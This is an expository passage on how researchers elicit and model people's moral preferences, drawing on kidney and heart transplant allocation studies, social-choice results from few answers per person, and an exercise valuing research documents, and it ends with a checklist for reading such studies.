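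The worry about adding up values is older than Kagan's article. *The Significance of Value Additivity* traces it to G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends additivity by changing the list of things that have value. Happiness seems worth less when a vicious person enjoys it, which looks like an interaction between happiness and virtue. But if we add people getting what they deserve to the list, the total can be a sum again. Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how to describe values systematically, so he takes an apparent counterexample as a reason to revise the description.

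The kidney participant may likewise care about young children losing a parent, and a young patient's dependents are a rough proxy for that. Even if this defence is right, it is little help to the researcher, because they have to fit a model before knowing which attributes would make the participant's utility additive.

### How people say they decide

Interactions and thresholds were common in the 20 interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Two participants said that dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young, which they took as a sign that the dependents were young. Three considered whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. One of them said that if one child or two might lose a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations."

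Half of the participants used thresholds or evaluated an attribute in some other non-linear way. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for another 5–10 years on average, and some participants then counted waiting time only if it fell in that range. A linear model gives a change from one to two years of waiting the same value as a change from five to six.

Some participants ranked the attributes instead of weighing them. One looked at life years first and considered dependents only if the life years were close. A rule like this can produce circular preferences, as in the following example with three patients, where "close" means within five years.

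| Patient | Life years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C because of their dependents. A and C are eight years apart in age, so the person decides between them on life years instead and prefers C. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them, however flexible it is.

Cycles also occur in the choices of AI language models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Across four tasks, including this one, they found more inconsistency than a single ranking with independent random errors could explain. A mixture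 of several rankings often predicted the choices better. A Bradley–Terry model would treat these cycles as noise.

The interviews also provide some support for linear models. Several participants gave patients points for each advantage, and one gave more points for dependents and life years. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that assigning weights was closest to what they did, although they could give only relative weights. However, people's accounts of their own decisions may be inaccurate, and some participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

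### Models with thresholds and if-then rules

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that can represent many of these habits. It converts each attribute into a score, using a curve learned from the person's answers. The curve can be a step for someone who uses a threshold, or flat for someone who ignores the attribute, and it can change with the value of another attribute. The model then adds each option's scores and compares the totals, as Bradley–Terry does.

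They tested it on answers from the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues and from five simulated respondents who followed rules taken from the interviews. They fitted it to each person separately, using 70% of that person's answers, and predicted the rest.

| Respondents | Logistic regression | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| First kidney study, 15 people | 90% | 90% |
| Second kidney study, 40 people | 89% | 90% |
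| Simulated rule-users | 85% | 89% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's decisions hardly any better, but it could describe them differently. For one participant in the first study, logistic regression showed that dependents and alcohol mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. The two-stage model also suggested that the first dependent counted far more than the second, and that life years mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Its accuracy for this person was 78%, compared with 76% for logistic regression.

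A difference of two points isn't enough to show that the participant follows those rules. The better evidence comes from the simulated respondents, whose rules Cousins and colleagues knew. One simulated respondent gave a patient a point for having any dependents and another for waiting more than six years, and the fitted curves rose at about those thresholds.

But each simulated respondent had answered 1,000 questions, and forty answers would probably be too few to find the steps. The fitted model also gives every patient a total score, so it can't reproduce a cycle like the one above.

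### Views about the whole rule

A participant may care about the combined outcome of all the decisions, such as whether each group of patients gets a fair share of the kidneys. Flanigan and Si call such a view inseparable, because the participant's preferred choice in one case depends on what happens in the others. In their example, a rule allocates two goods, one at a time, between two recipients, here called Ana and Ben. Someone wants Ana to get 51% of the goods and Ben 49%. The penalty for missing these targets is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired shares.

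| Rule | Ana's share | Ben's share | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good each | 50% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Both to Ana | 100% | 0% | 0.4802 |
| Both to Ben | 0% | 100% | 0.5202 |

A comparison query asks who should get the first good without specifying who gets the second. If the second goes to Ben, giving the first to Ana lowers the penalty by 0.52. If the second goes to Ana, giving the first to Ben lowers it by 0.48. A person who gives both possibilities equal weight will therefore lean slightly towards Ana. The same calculation applies to the second good, so they lean towards Ana there too.

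A model that assigns value only to goods given to Ana can match these answers perfectly, including how often the person makes each choice. But it then recommends giving both goods to Ana. The person wanted an almost even split, so this is nearly the worst rule by their own standard.

If the targets are exactly equal, the two possibilities cancel and the view has no effect on the answers. Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on favouring Ana, who is a relative. The answers reflect only the family preference, so the fitted model again gives Ana everything. By the person's own weights, giving Ana both goods scores 0.10, giving each person one scores 0.95, and giving Ben both scores 0. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such queries can reveal the weight of a view that cancels completely, even if the researcher knows that the person may hold it.

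The cancellation depends on how people fill in the missing information. Someone who remembers giving the first good to Ana might give the second to Ben. Their answers would then show some of the desire for balance, but a model that scores each case separately would probably treat it as inconsistency.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking people to compare whole systems. In the heart transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues described each system by its overall results, including the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. A person who cares about that rate can show that in a single choice. But a positive linear weight always favours a higher rate, so it can't represent a target such as 51%. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first, then using those priorities to interpret their choices.

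### Why linear weights can win with forty questions

The drawback of richer models is that they leave more to learn from the same answers. Zilberstein and colleagues compared linear weights with three language models, which aren't restricted to a linear rule. For each of the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in words, they tested every method on the same ten new questions.

| Prediction method | Correct answers |
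|---|---|
| Linear weights | 82.3% |
| Language model given the person's answers and explanations | 64.6–73.1% |
| Language model also given the linear weights | 72.3–79.2% |
| Linear weights for clear gaps, language model for close calls | 74.6–77.7% |

The last method differs from the first only on close calls, so the language models must have done worse than linear weights there, where we might expect an explanation to help most. However, the gap between the best language model result and linear weights is only four answers out of 130. Two of the three language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral 7B, were also small, and a stronger one might do better. The comparison supports keeping the linear model for prediction, but it doesn't show that the participants' preferences are linear.

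Statisticians describe the choice between simple and rich models as a trade-off between bias and variance:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited answers, because the model class is wrong. Variance is how much the fitted model would change if the researcher had collected a different set of answers. A more flexible model class usually lowers the bias and raises the variance.

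With eight attributes, a linear model has eight weights. Adding an interaction weight for every pair of attributes brings the total to 36. When answers are noisy, the estimation error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of weights to answers. If this error alone made the linear model get 10% of choices wrong after 40 questions, it would make the model with interactions get about 21% wrong.

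Suppose the best linear model gets 5% of choices wrong, while the larger model could be exactly right. The table combines the two errors using the formula above, treating the share of wrong choices as proportional to the size of the error.

| Answers | Linear model | Model with all interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11% | 21% |
| 160 | 7% | 11% |
| 560 | 6% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 4% |

The wrong model is better until the participant has answered about 560 questions. With 40 questions, it is still better unless even the best linear weights would get more than about 19% of choices wrong. These numbers depend on the invented starting point of 10%, but the direction of the result doesn't.

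The researcher can't tell which model is right from a good fit to the answers. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting result implies that a model with 36 weights can almost always match 40 answers perfectly, even if the participant tossed a coin for each one. A model with eight weights could do so for about one in 28,000 sets of 40 coin tosses.

Researchers can include some interactions without including all of them. Adding one interaction to the eight weights raises the estimation error by only about 6%. In their models of real participants, Cousins and colleagues let at most one attribute change the effect of the others, and chose that attribute by checking predictions on answers they had set aside. Keswani and colleagues suggest including interactions but penalising large weights on them, so that an interaction matters only if the answers clearly support it.

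A researcher who suspects an interaction can also test it directly, by asking about the same trade-off once with two young patients and once with two old ones. A participant who has linear preferences and makes no errors will choose the same way both times. But testing all 28 pairs of attributes would take at least 56 questions, so in a session of 40 the researcher can test only the interactions they already have some reason to expect, for example from interviews.

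## What one or two answers per person say about a group

We can learn very little about a person from one answer. If weights can be positive or negative, the answer rules out only half of the possible weight vectors. Developers of language models typically don't record who gave which answer, so someone who compared fifty pairs of replies appears in the training data as fifty unrelated choices. But a researcher studying a group doesn't need a good model of any member, because the errors in many poor estimates can cancel out.

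In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out what a researcher can determine from so few answers per person. In their model, everyone has a linear utility function whose weight vector has length 1. The researcher draws people at random from a large population and asks each of them one or two questions.

### The average weights from one answer each

Suppose the researcher also draws the questions at random, with the differences between the two options equally likely to point in any direction. After each answer, the researcher subtracts the attributes of the rejected option from those of the chosen one. If one person answered endless questions, these vectors would average out to

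average of (chosen − rejected) = k × w.

The average points the same way as the person's weights w, because the differences lean to one side of w as often as the other. If all the differences have length 1, the constant k depends only on the number of attributes. It is 0.637 for two attributes and 0.375 for five.

The constant k is the same for everyone, so the answers can come from different people. The average difference is then k times the population's average weight vector. If 60% of people care only about life years and 40% only about waiting time, the average difference is (0.382, 0.255), and dividing by k, which is 0.637, gives average weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

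The average weights are enough to find the option with the highest average utility, because under linear utility, an option's average utility is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its average weight.

With five attributes and error-free answers, about 570 people are enough to estimate one average weight with a standard error of 0.05. Each person's individual estimate would be a vector of length 2.7, although their true weight vector has length 1.

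### Two groups with identical answers

One answer per person can't determine what people disagree about. Suppose a developer asks people to compare chatbot replies that differ in length and formality. In Group L, half of the people want long replies, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In Group F, half want formal replies, half want casual ones, and nobody cares about length.

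Every question splits both groups evenly, assuming that members toss a coin when two replies differ only in an attribute their group ignores. The average weights are zero in both groups, so every reply has an average utility of zero.

Each person now answers two questions. The first is a choice between a long casual reply and a short formal one, and the second is between a long formal reply and a short casual one.

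| Reply chosen | Group L | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Long both times | 50% | 0% |
| Short both times | 50% | 0% |
| Long, then short | 0% | 50% |
| Short, then long | 0% | 50% |

On each question, half the people in each group pick the long reply. But everyone in Group L picks the same length both times, while everyone in Group F picks one long reply and one short one. If the developer deletes the record of which answers came from the same person, the two groups' data become identical.

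A very long reply pleases half of Group L and annoys the other half, while Group F doesn't mind it. A developer who can offer two replies should give Group L a long one and a short one, and Group F a formal one and a casual one.

Single answers determine how much people differ in total, but not how that total divides between the length and formality weights. Every weight vector has length 1, so the variances of the weights add up to 1 minus the squared length of the average vector. This total is 1 in both groups.

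### Why two answers are enough

To measure the spread of a weight, the researcher needs the average of its square. A single answer gives an estimate of the weight equal to the difference on that attribute divided by k, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the person's choice. Squaring the estimate removes the sign, so the result is the same whichever option the person chose.

If each person answers two independent questions, the researcher can multiply the two resulting estimates of that person's weight on an attribute. On average, the product equals the squared weight, which for length is 1 in Group L and 0 in Group F. In the five-attribute case, the researcher needs about 810 people to get a standard error of 0.05.

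Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two answers per person determine the entire distribution of weights in a group. One answer can provide an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of any odd power of a person's weight, such as w or w³. Multiplying an estimate of w from the first answer by an estimate of w³ from the second gives an estimate of w⁴. The same method works for products of different weights. Averaging these estimates across people gives an estimate of the group's average for each power and product, and only one distribution of weights fits all of those averages.

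Learning fine details from two answers per person may take a very large sample. For fourth powers with five attributes, the guarantee for two answers requires about two million times as many people as the guarantee for four, ignoring unspecified constants. Both guarantees are upper bounds on the number of people needed, so the real gap may be smaller.

A single graded answer per person also determines the distribution. If the developer asks who strongly prefers the longer of two otherwise identical replies, half of Group L says yes and nobody in Group F does. The proof covers almost every threshold for "strongly", but it assumes that everyone uses the same threshold. Ge, Halpern and colleagues do not establish how many people this method needs.

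*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking people to pick the best of three options can identify correlations between preferences, which pairwise comparisons can't. Each pick gives two comparisons that are known to come from the same person.

### When everyone agrees on one attribute

The example of Groups L and F depends on people with exactly opposite weights. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) shows that one choice per person can identify the whole distribution if all the weight vectors lie in the same half of the sphere. This condition holds if, for example, everyone prefers patients who would gain more life years.

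With two attributes and positive weights, each question tests whether a person's weight on life years is above some threshold, so the researcher can test different thresholds on different people. If 80% are above 0.25 and 30% are above 0.5, half of the population has a weight between those two values.

A kidney study may therefore be able to measure disagreement from one answer per person. However, Gautier and Kitamura warn that small errors in the proportions can cause large errors in the estimated distribution. The calculation also assumes that each person's weights are fixed. If everyone instead drew new weights from the same distribution before each question, as under preference noise, one answer per person would give the same proportions. A second answer from each person would distinguish the two cases.

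### The assumptions behind the results

The proofs require utility to be linear in attributes the researcher knows, so a missing attribute or an interaction can bias the averages. They also require a random sample, and people who volunteer to compare chatbot replies may not want what other users want.

The researcher must also be able to construct a pair of options that differ in any chosen direction. This is easy with invented patients but harder with real chatbot replies, because longer replies may tend to be more formal. Ge, Halpern and colleagues name learning from a restricted set of questions as an important open problem.

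Giving every weight vector a length of 1 is partly an ethical decision. People's choices don't reveal how much they care overall, so the researcher has to decide how much each person counts. With length 1, a person who cares equally about two attributes has two weights of about 0.71, which add up to about 1.41, while a person who cares about only one attribute has a total of 1. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 instead would give different averages and might change which option comes out best.

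### What survives noise

Most of the results still hold if people make random errors, as long as the chance of each answer depends only on the utility gap. By the same symmetry, the average difference still points towards the average weights, but the constant k is smaller. A researcher who only wants the option with the highest average utility doesn't need to know k. Ge, Halpern and colleagues extend their results to noisy answers for one, two or more comparisons per person, but not for graded answers.

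Noise can greatly increase the number of people needed, especially for measuring spread. Suppose the options have five attributes, people answer by the Bradley–Terry formula, and the largest utility gap is 1, so people choose the better option at most 73% of the time. Estimating an average weight with a standard error of 0.05 then takes about 8,600 people, compared with 570 without noise. Estimating the average squared weight takes about 184,000 instead of 810. Larger differences between the options would make the answers more reliable and reduce these numbers.

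The claim about the entire distribution also needs a condition on the noise. If the chance of picking an option rose linearly with the utility gap, pairs of answers would determine the averages and the spread but no finer details. The Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight over small gaps, so those details would be very hard to learn in practice.

Repeating the same question to the same person measures disagreement without assuming linear utility. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that

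disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2,

where both terms are the chance that two answers to the question differ. Lasting disagreement, τ, is 0 if everyone has the same chance of picking each option, and 1 if the population consists of two equal camps that never waver. On a question that splits people evenly, two strangers disagree half the time. If people who don't remember their first answers contradict them 18% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.50 − 0.18) = 0.64.

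An even split could also mean that everyone was undecided and had to pick something. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "cannot decide" option measures indecision directly. Their model assumes that, without this option, undecided people pick either answer with equal probability. The kidney experiment with a coin option gives reason to doubt that assumption.

### Why fixed data sets give worse results

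Earlier research on the same linear model reached much more pessimistic conclusions. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) considers a fixed list of options and a fixed set of voters, each of whom ranks the whole list. Under any voting rule that doesn't use chance, the best option can have many times the average utility of the winner, and this worst-case factor grows at least as fast as the square of the number of attributes. Choosing partly at random reduces the factor, but it still grows with the square root of the number of attributes.

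Suppose there are only two patients. Patient A is better by 1 on life years, patient B is better by 1 on waiting time, and 51% of voters prefer A. The table shows two populations that would vote this way. Each person's weights add up to 1.

| Voters for A: weight on life years | Voters for B: weight on life years | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
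| 1 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The rankings are the same in both populations, so no voting rule can determine which patient is better for the population. A researcher who can invent new patients could ask a fresh sample of voters a question that tests whether their weight on life years is above 0.75. Nobody's weight is above 0.75 in the first population, but 51% of people's weights are in the second. One answer per person to varied questions can therefore be more informative than everyone's full ranking of a fixed list.

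If the options aren't described by attributes, varied questions aren't enough to identify the one with the highest average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) allow any utilities between 0 and 1 and assume Bradley–Terry noise. In their example, a small minority loves one option and cares about no other, while the majority slightly prefers every other option to it. If the minority is the right size, every comparison splits evenly, so it's impossible to tell from the data which option the minority loves. When noise is low enough that people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, the minority's favorite has 2.5 times the average utility of any other option. Ge, Halpern and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that everyone's weight vector has the same length, so nobody is nearly indifferent to everything.

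*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) also drops the assumption that utility is linear. The paper proves that anonymous comparisons then can't determine which option has the highest average utility, and that most practical methods can't recover the variance either. Linking two answers from each person makes it possible to estimate the variance, but finding the best option exactly requires more information about who answered.

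Training on anonymous answers may cause only a modest loss of accuracy in practice. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user who wanted long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous answers matched the users' average preference in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for a model trained on comparisons where all three types had given the same answer.

### Keeping answers linked

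Data without respondent identifiers can still be useful for estimating average weights. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that standard training on anonymous comparisons uses only the proportion of people who gave each answer to each question. Such training would therefore produce the same model for Group L as for Group F. Collecting more anonymous answers wouldn't help, and no analysis of them could tell the groups apart better than chance.

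A researcher can link each respondent's answers by labeling them all with the same random code instead of a name. If sixty linked answers might identify someone, the researcher could split them into thirty pairs and give each pair its own code. Under the assumptions above, the pairs would still determine how weights vary across the population, but nobody could use them to fit a model of any one person.

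## How to read the results of an elicitation study

A published elicitation study usually reports a set of weights or values, and often a recommendation based on them. How much to trust each depends on the questions the study asked. This section examines two studies: an informal exercise that valued research documents and a larger project that designed a policy for allocating donor hearts.

### Six researchers and fifteen documents

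*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) asked six researchers to value 15 documents. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.) The documents ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. Each researcher spent an hour or two. Sempere hoped they would agree well enough to define a unit of research value, which forecasters could use to help decide what to fund.

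The researchers used an app that shows two documents and asks how many times more valuable one is than the other. An answer of 50 means one copy of the first is worth as much as 50 of the second. The app picks the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, which needs at most 45 of the 105 possible pairs for 15 documents. The app never asks about a pair whose order follows from earlier answers, so nobody can give circular preferences.

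To turn the ratios into values, Sempere gave one document, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a value of 1. For each other document, the program finds chains of answers that connect it to this reference and either always rise or always fall in value. It multiplies the ratios along each chain and takes the geometric mean of the results. If three chains put a document at 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, its value is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

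In *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, Sempere argues against the simpler method of comparing every document directly with the reference, because it would hide people's inconsistencies. Suppose someone thinks A is worth 2 of B, B is worth 10 of C, and A is worth 100 of C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 20 of C, which conflicts with the third, but the answers still rank A first, B second and C third.

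The six researchers' answers contained many such conflicts. Misha Yagudin's answers about four neighbouring documents implied that the best was worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as much as the worst, but in a direct comparison Yagudin put the ratio at 33. Gavin Leech tried hard to be consistent and mostly succeeded, yet for one pair of documents, one chain of comparisons implied a ratio of 10 and another implied 50,000.

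The researchers ranked the documents in roughly the same order but disagreed widely about how much their values differed. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the top document was worth about 130,000 times as much as the bottom one. Leech's spanned 12.6, a factor of about four trillion. Ranges this large can be reasonable. One commenter argued that a short wiki entry had 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Together, these make a difference of at least 11 orders of magnitude.

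Some participants were also unsure whether "value" meant everything that followed from a document or only what wouldn't have happened without it. Linch Zhang, one of the six, commented that it is hard to have any intuition about value in the second meaning without long thought, because most of a document's impact may depend on a few specific events, such as whether it changed one funder's mind.

### What a statistical model adds

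Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, fitted a regression to the same answers. If document i has value vᵢ, the model assumes

log(stated ratio of i to j) = log vᵢ − log vⱼ + σε,

where ε is a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The Bradley–Terry model also works with the difference between two utilities, but here the person states the difference instead of only choosing a side. The regression uses all of a researcher's answers at once and gives a confidence interval for every value.

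These intervals are very wide. Leech's 95% interval puts the value of Shannon's paper at 135 to 150,222 times that of the reference document. The midpoint on the log scale is about 4,500, which would look precise if Moss had published it without the interval. When Moss combined all six researchers' results, the interval was still 44 to 10,740. Moss doubts that this width is right, because the model treats every document as equally hard to judge. The researchers may also have made different assumptions about how soon someone else would have invented information theory.

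The model also measures each person's inconsistency by σ. The table shows σ converted to the factor by which an answer typically differs from the fitted ratio.

| Researcher | σ | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Linch Zhang | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Misha Yagudin | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Ozzie Gooen | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Fin Moorhouse | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| Gavin Leech | 2.22 | 9.2 |

Leech comes out as the least consistent, although Sempere had described Leech's answers as generally consistent. A few outliers explain the difference. When Moss removed four of them, Leech's σ fell to 0.87, similar to most of the others'. Moss therefore suggests a robust regression, which gives outliers less influence. Moss also advises people not to aim for consistency, because someone who calculates each answer from the previous ones will look reliable but add little new information.

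The method of combining answers also affects the results. In Moss's regression, Leech's highest and lowest values are about 20 apart on the natural log scale, or 8.7 orders of magnitude. Sempere's chains gave a span of 12.6 orders of magnitude for the same researcher, so almost four of those orders of magnitude come from the method of calculation.

### Which conclusions survive

The broad order of the documents is still reliable. Moss measured the researchers' agreement on the log values at 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, although it was only 0.40 between Moorhouse and Leech. Leech's top and bottom documents are so far apart in value that no plausible error could reverse their order.

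Close rankings are unreliable. Leech's estimates put Shannon's paper above *Superintelligence* by 1 to 2 on the log scale, but Leech answered only two questions about *Superintelligence*, so the standard error of that gap is at least 2.22/√2, or about 1.6. Specific ratios, such as "4,500 times as valuable", are even less reliable.

Sempere's more modest conclusion, that respected researchers have poorly developed views about the relative value of research, holds up well. Sempere dropped the plan to use the average as a standard of value, at least until the methods improved.

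A follow-up supports this caution. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value nine grants by the funder Open Philanthropy. Most used two methods. One was the app, which now accepted ranges such as "1 to 10". The other was a tree in which they compared each grant with a reference grant, and each reference grant with a year of a well-known researcher's work. In many cases, a researcher's two 90% intervals for the same grant didn't overlap.

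After an hour of discussion, the researchers' final intervals mostly overlapped. But one interval for the first grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000, and an interval that wide easily overlaps with others. The researchers may also have deferred to each other, so Sempere treats the convergence as only weak evidence of accuracy. For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step through which a grant could have an effect, which takes longer but lets others check the assumptions.

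### The heart-transplant study

The table lists the six outcomes that Zilberstein and colleagues used to describe each allocation system, along with each outcome's range and the weights that the hybrid algorithm estimated.

| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
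| Transplant within a year of joining the list | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The researchers recruited participants through academic communities. Of the 26 participants, 14 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The researchers excluded another 22 people who began but didn't finish. The results describe the values of a small and unusually educated group, although the paper's title refers to "human values".

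Participants each answered about 40 questions, then ten random ones that the algorithm hadn't used. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these ten-question answers, or 80.0% without the 12 questions where people said "too close to call". With 26 participants, each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The weights predicted 82.3% of answers from the 13 people who had explained some of their choices in words, and about 69% from the other 13.

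The predictions were less accurate than the algorithm's stopping rule would suggest. The algorithm assumes that answers are almost free of error and stops when it has estimated the weights to within 0.05. By the rule for evenly spread questions, weights that close would make only about 2% of predictions wrong, but 20% were wrong. Participants may have made mistakes when answering, their preferences may not be linear, or the weights may be less accurate than the guarantee suggests. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the study can't be used to estimate the highest accuracy possible given the noise in people's answers. If people answer 10% of questions by mistake, correcting for this would raise the measured accuracy from 80% to about 87%.

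Zilberstein and colleagues also report an accuracy of 93.6%, which counts a wrong prediction as correct if the model puts the two systems within 0.1 of each other. With a large enough tolerance, every prediction would count as correct, so 93.6% isn't comparable with accuracy figures from other studies. It does suggest that about two-thirds of the mistakes were on pairs the model rated almost equally, where a wrong choice matters little.

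The standard deviations of the weights in the table show how much people differed, not how precisely the study measured each person's weights. The average weights on life years and survival have sampling errors of about 0.03 and 0.04, so the gap of 0.09 between them isn't enough to be confident that a larger group would put life years first. The weight on patients who are hard to match has a standard deviation larger than its mean. Since weights can't be negative, a few people must have given this outcome a lot of weight while most gave it very little.

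A weight also can only be interpreted alongside the range of its attribute. Here, the weight of 0.37 on life years is the value of going from 5 life years per heart to 22. If the researchers had used a range half as wide, the same preferences would give life years a weight of 0.23 and survival 0.34, and survival would look like the top priority. Exchange rates don't depend on the range, so one more life year per heart is worth about four percentage points of survival in both cases.

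### What the scores of 0.66 and 0.95 measure

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights to get one utility function for the whole group. That function is enough to find the policy with the highest average utility. If every person's weights are accurate to within 0.05, so is the average. Averaging partly cancels independent errors, but not errors that participants share. For example, the published sample question shows life years in the top row of the table. If people pay most attention to the top row, both their individual weights and the average will exaggerate the importance of life years.

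The study trained a policy on data from January to March 2019 and simulated it on the patients and donors of the following nine months. The greedy policy in the table gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years. The hindsight policy is computed with advance information about which hearts and patients will arrive.

| Policy | Life years per heart | Miles per heart | Utility | Score relative to hindsight |
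|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 610 | 0.308 | 0.66 |
| Greedy | 10.21 | 745 | 0.430 | 0.92 |
| Optimised for the average weights | 10.10 | 731 | 0.441 | 0.95 |
| Hindsight | 10.06 | 322 | 0.466 | 1 |

The study uses the elicited utility function both to optimise the policy and to score the result. The scores therefore show that the optimisation worked, but any error in the weights also affects them. If the true average weights were 0.28 on life years and 0.37 on survival, the reverse of the estimates, the current policy would score 0.74 against the same hindsight allocation, and the optimised policy would still score 0.95.

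The scores also depend on an arbitrary zero. Adding 1 to every utility changes nobody's preferences, but it would raise a score of 0.66 to 0.89 and a score of 0.95 to 0.98. We can avoid this problem by measuring how much of the gap between the current policy and hindsight a new policy closes. The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap. The greedy policy, which ignores the survey and maximises life years, closes 77%, so most of the improvement is possible without the survey.

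To test this independently, researchers would show new people the simulated outcomes of these policies, without saying which policy produced each outcome, and ask which they prefer.

### Outcomes or patients?

In most studies of organ allocation, researchers ask participants either which patient should get the organ or which characteristic should matter more. The United States used the second kind of question to develop its current system for allocating lungs. In a typical exercise, people say whether blood type or distance should count for more, all else being equal.

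Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking such questions confuses means with ends. Someone may favour the sickest patients because they expect this to prevent the most deaths. Whether it does depends on how many hearts arrive, who else is waiting and how long the sickest live after surgery, and a participant can't work this out from a table. They would rather ask people what the system should achieve, then have a computer find the rule that best achieves it.

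The argument is convincing for people who care only about outcomes. But some participants in the kidney studies cared about what individual patients deserve, for example because of past behaviour, and none of the six outcomes covers that. People may also find it harder to imagine a change in a transplant rate than a choice between two patients. A study could ask both kinds of question and check whether the policy whose outcomes people prefer also leads to individual decisions they can accept.

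### Questions to ask of any study

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. **Is the claim about weights, predictions or decisions?** Each needs its own evidence, because a model with the wrong weights can still predict well or make good decisions.
2. **How many answers are there per attribute?** It is better still to divide by the number of values the researcher has to estimate. Leech gave fewer than 40 answers for 14 unknown values, or less than three each. The heart study had about eight per free weight and a session of the second kidney study fifteen, though the heart study chose its questions more carefully.
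3. **Did the researchers test accuracy on new questions, and compare it with how often people repeat their own answers?** Accuracy on the answers used for fitting is usually too high. An accuracy of 80% is excellent for someone whose noise limits any model to 82%, and poor for someone with a limit of 98%.
4. **Does the study give a range for each weight?** The differences between people are not a substitute. The range should also cover what happens if the researchers leave out a few answers, since four answers made most of the difference to Leech's σ.
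5. **Would another model class change the recommendation?** The researchers can refit the model with a curve for one attribute, or with an interaction they have reason to expect. If the recommendation changes, it depends on an assumption that the answers may not support.

Many papers don't report enough to answer these questions. Choice experiments are common in health economics, but their reporting standards have lagged behind, according to the University of Melbourne's *Publication of the DIRECT checklist*. Jemimah Ride and Ilias Goranitis developed the checklist with help from 45 experts to show authors which details to include.

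### Recommending what every consistent utility function supports

A researcher can make a recommendation without picking one set of weights. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, argue that picking one utility function from those consistent with the person's comparisons is arbitrary, and propose using all of them. An option is necessarily preferred to another if every function in this set gives it at least as much utility. It is possibly preferred if at least one function does.

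Before the first answer, an option is necessarily preferred only to options that it matches or beats on every attribute. Each informative answer shrinks the consistent set, which adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones. Where the necessary and possible relations still differ on a pair of options, the answers so far don't determine which one the person prefers.

For example, the participant described earlier gives life years a weight of w and waiting time a weight of 1 − w. Two answers have shown that w is between 0.35 and 0.7. One of four patients can get a kidney.

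| Patient | Life years | Waiting time | Utility if w = 0.35 | Utility if w = 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.445 | 0.690 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.655 | 0.410 | 0.280 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.495 | 0.390 | 0.300 |

Each utility is linear in w, so checking the two ends of w's range is enough. B has higher utility than D at both ends, so B is necessarily preferred to D, even though D has waited longer. C is also necessarily preferred to D. The researcher can therefore rule out D, but can't yet say who should get the kidney because the order of A, B and C depends on w.

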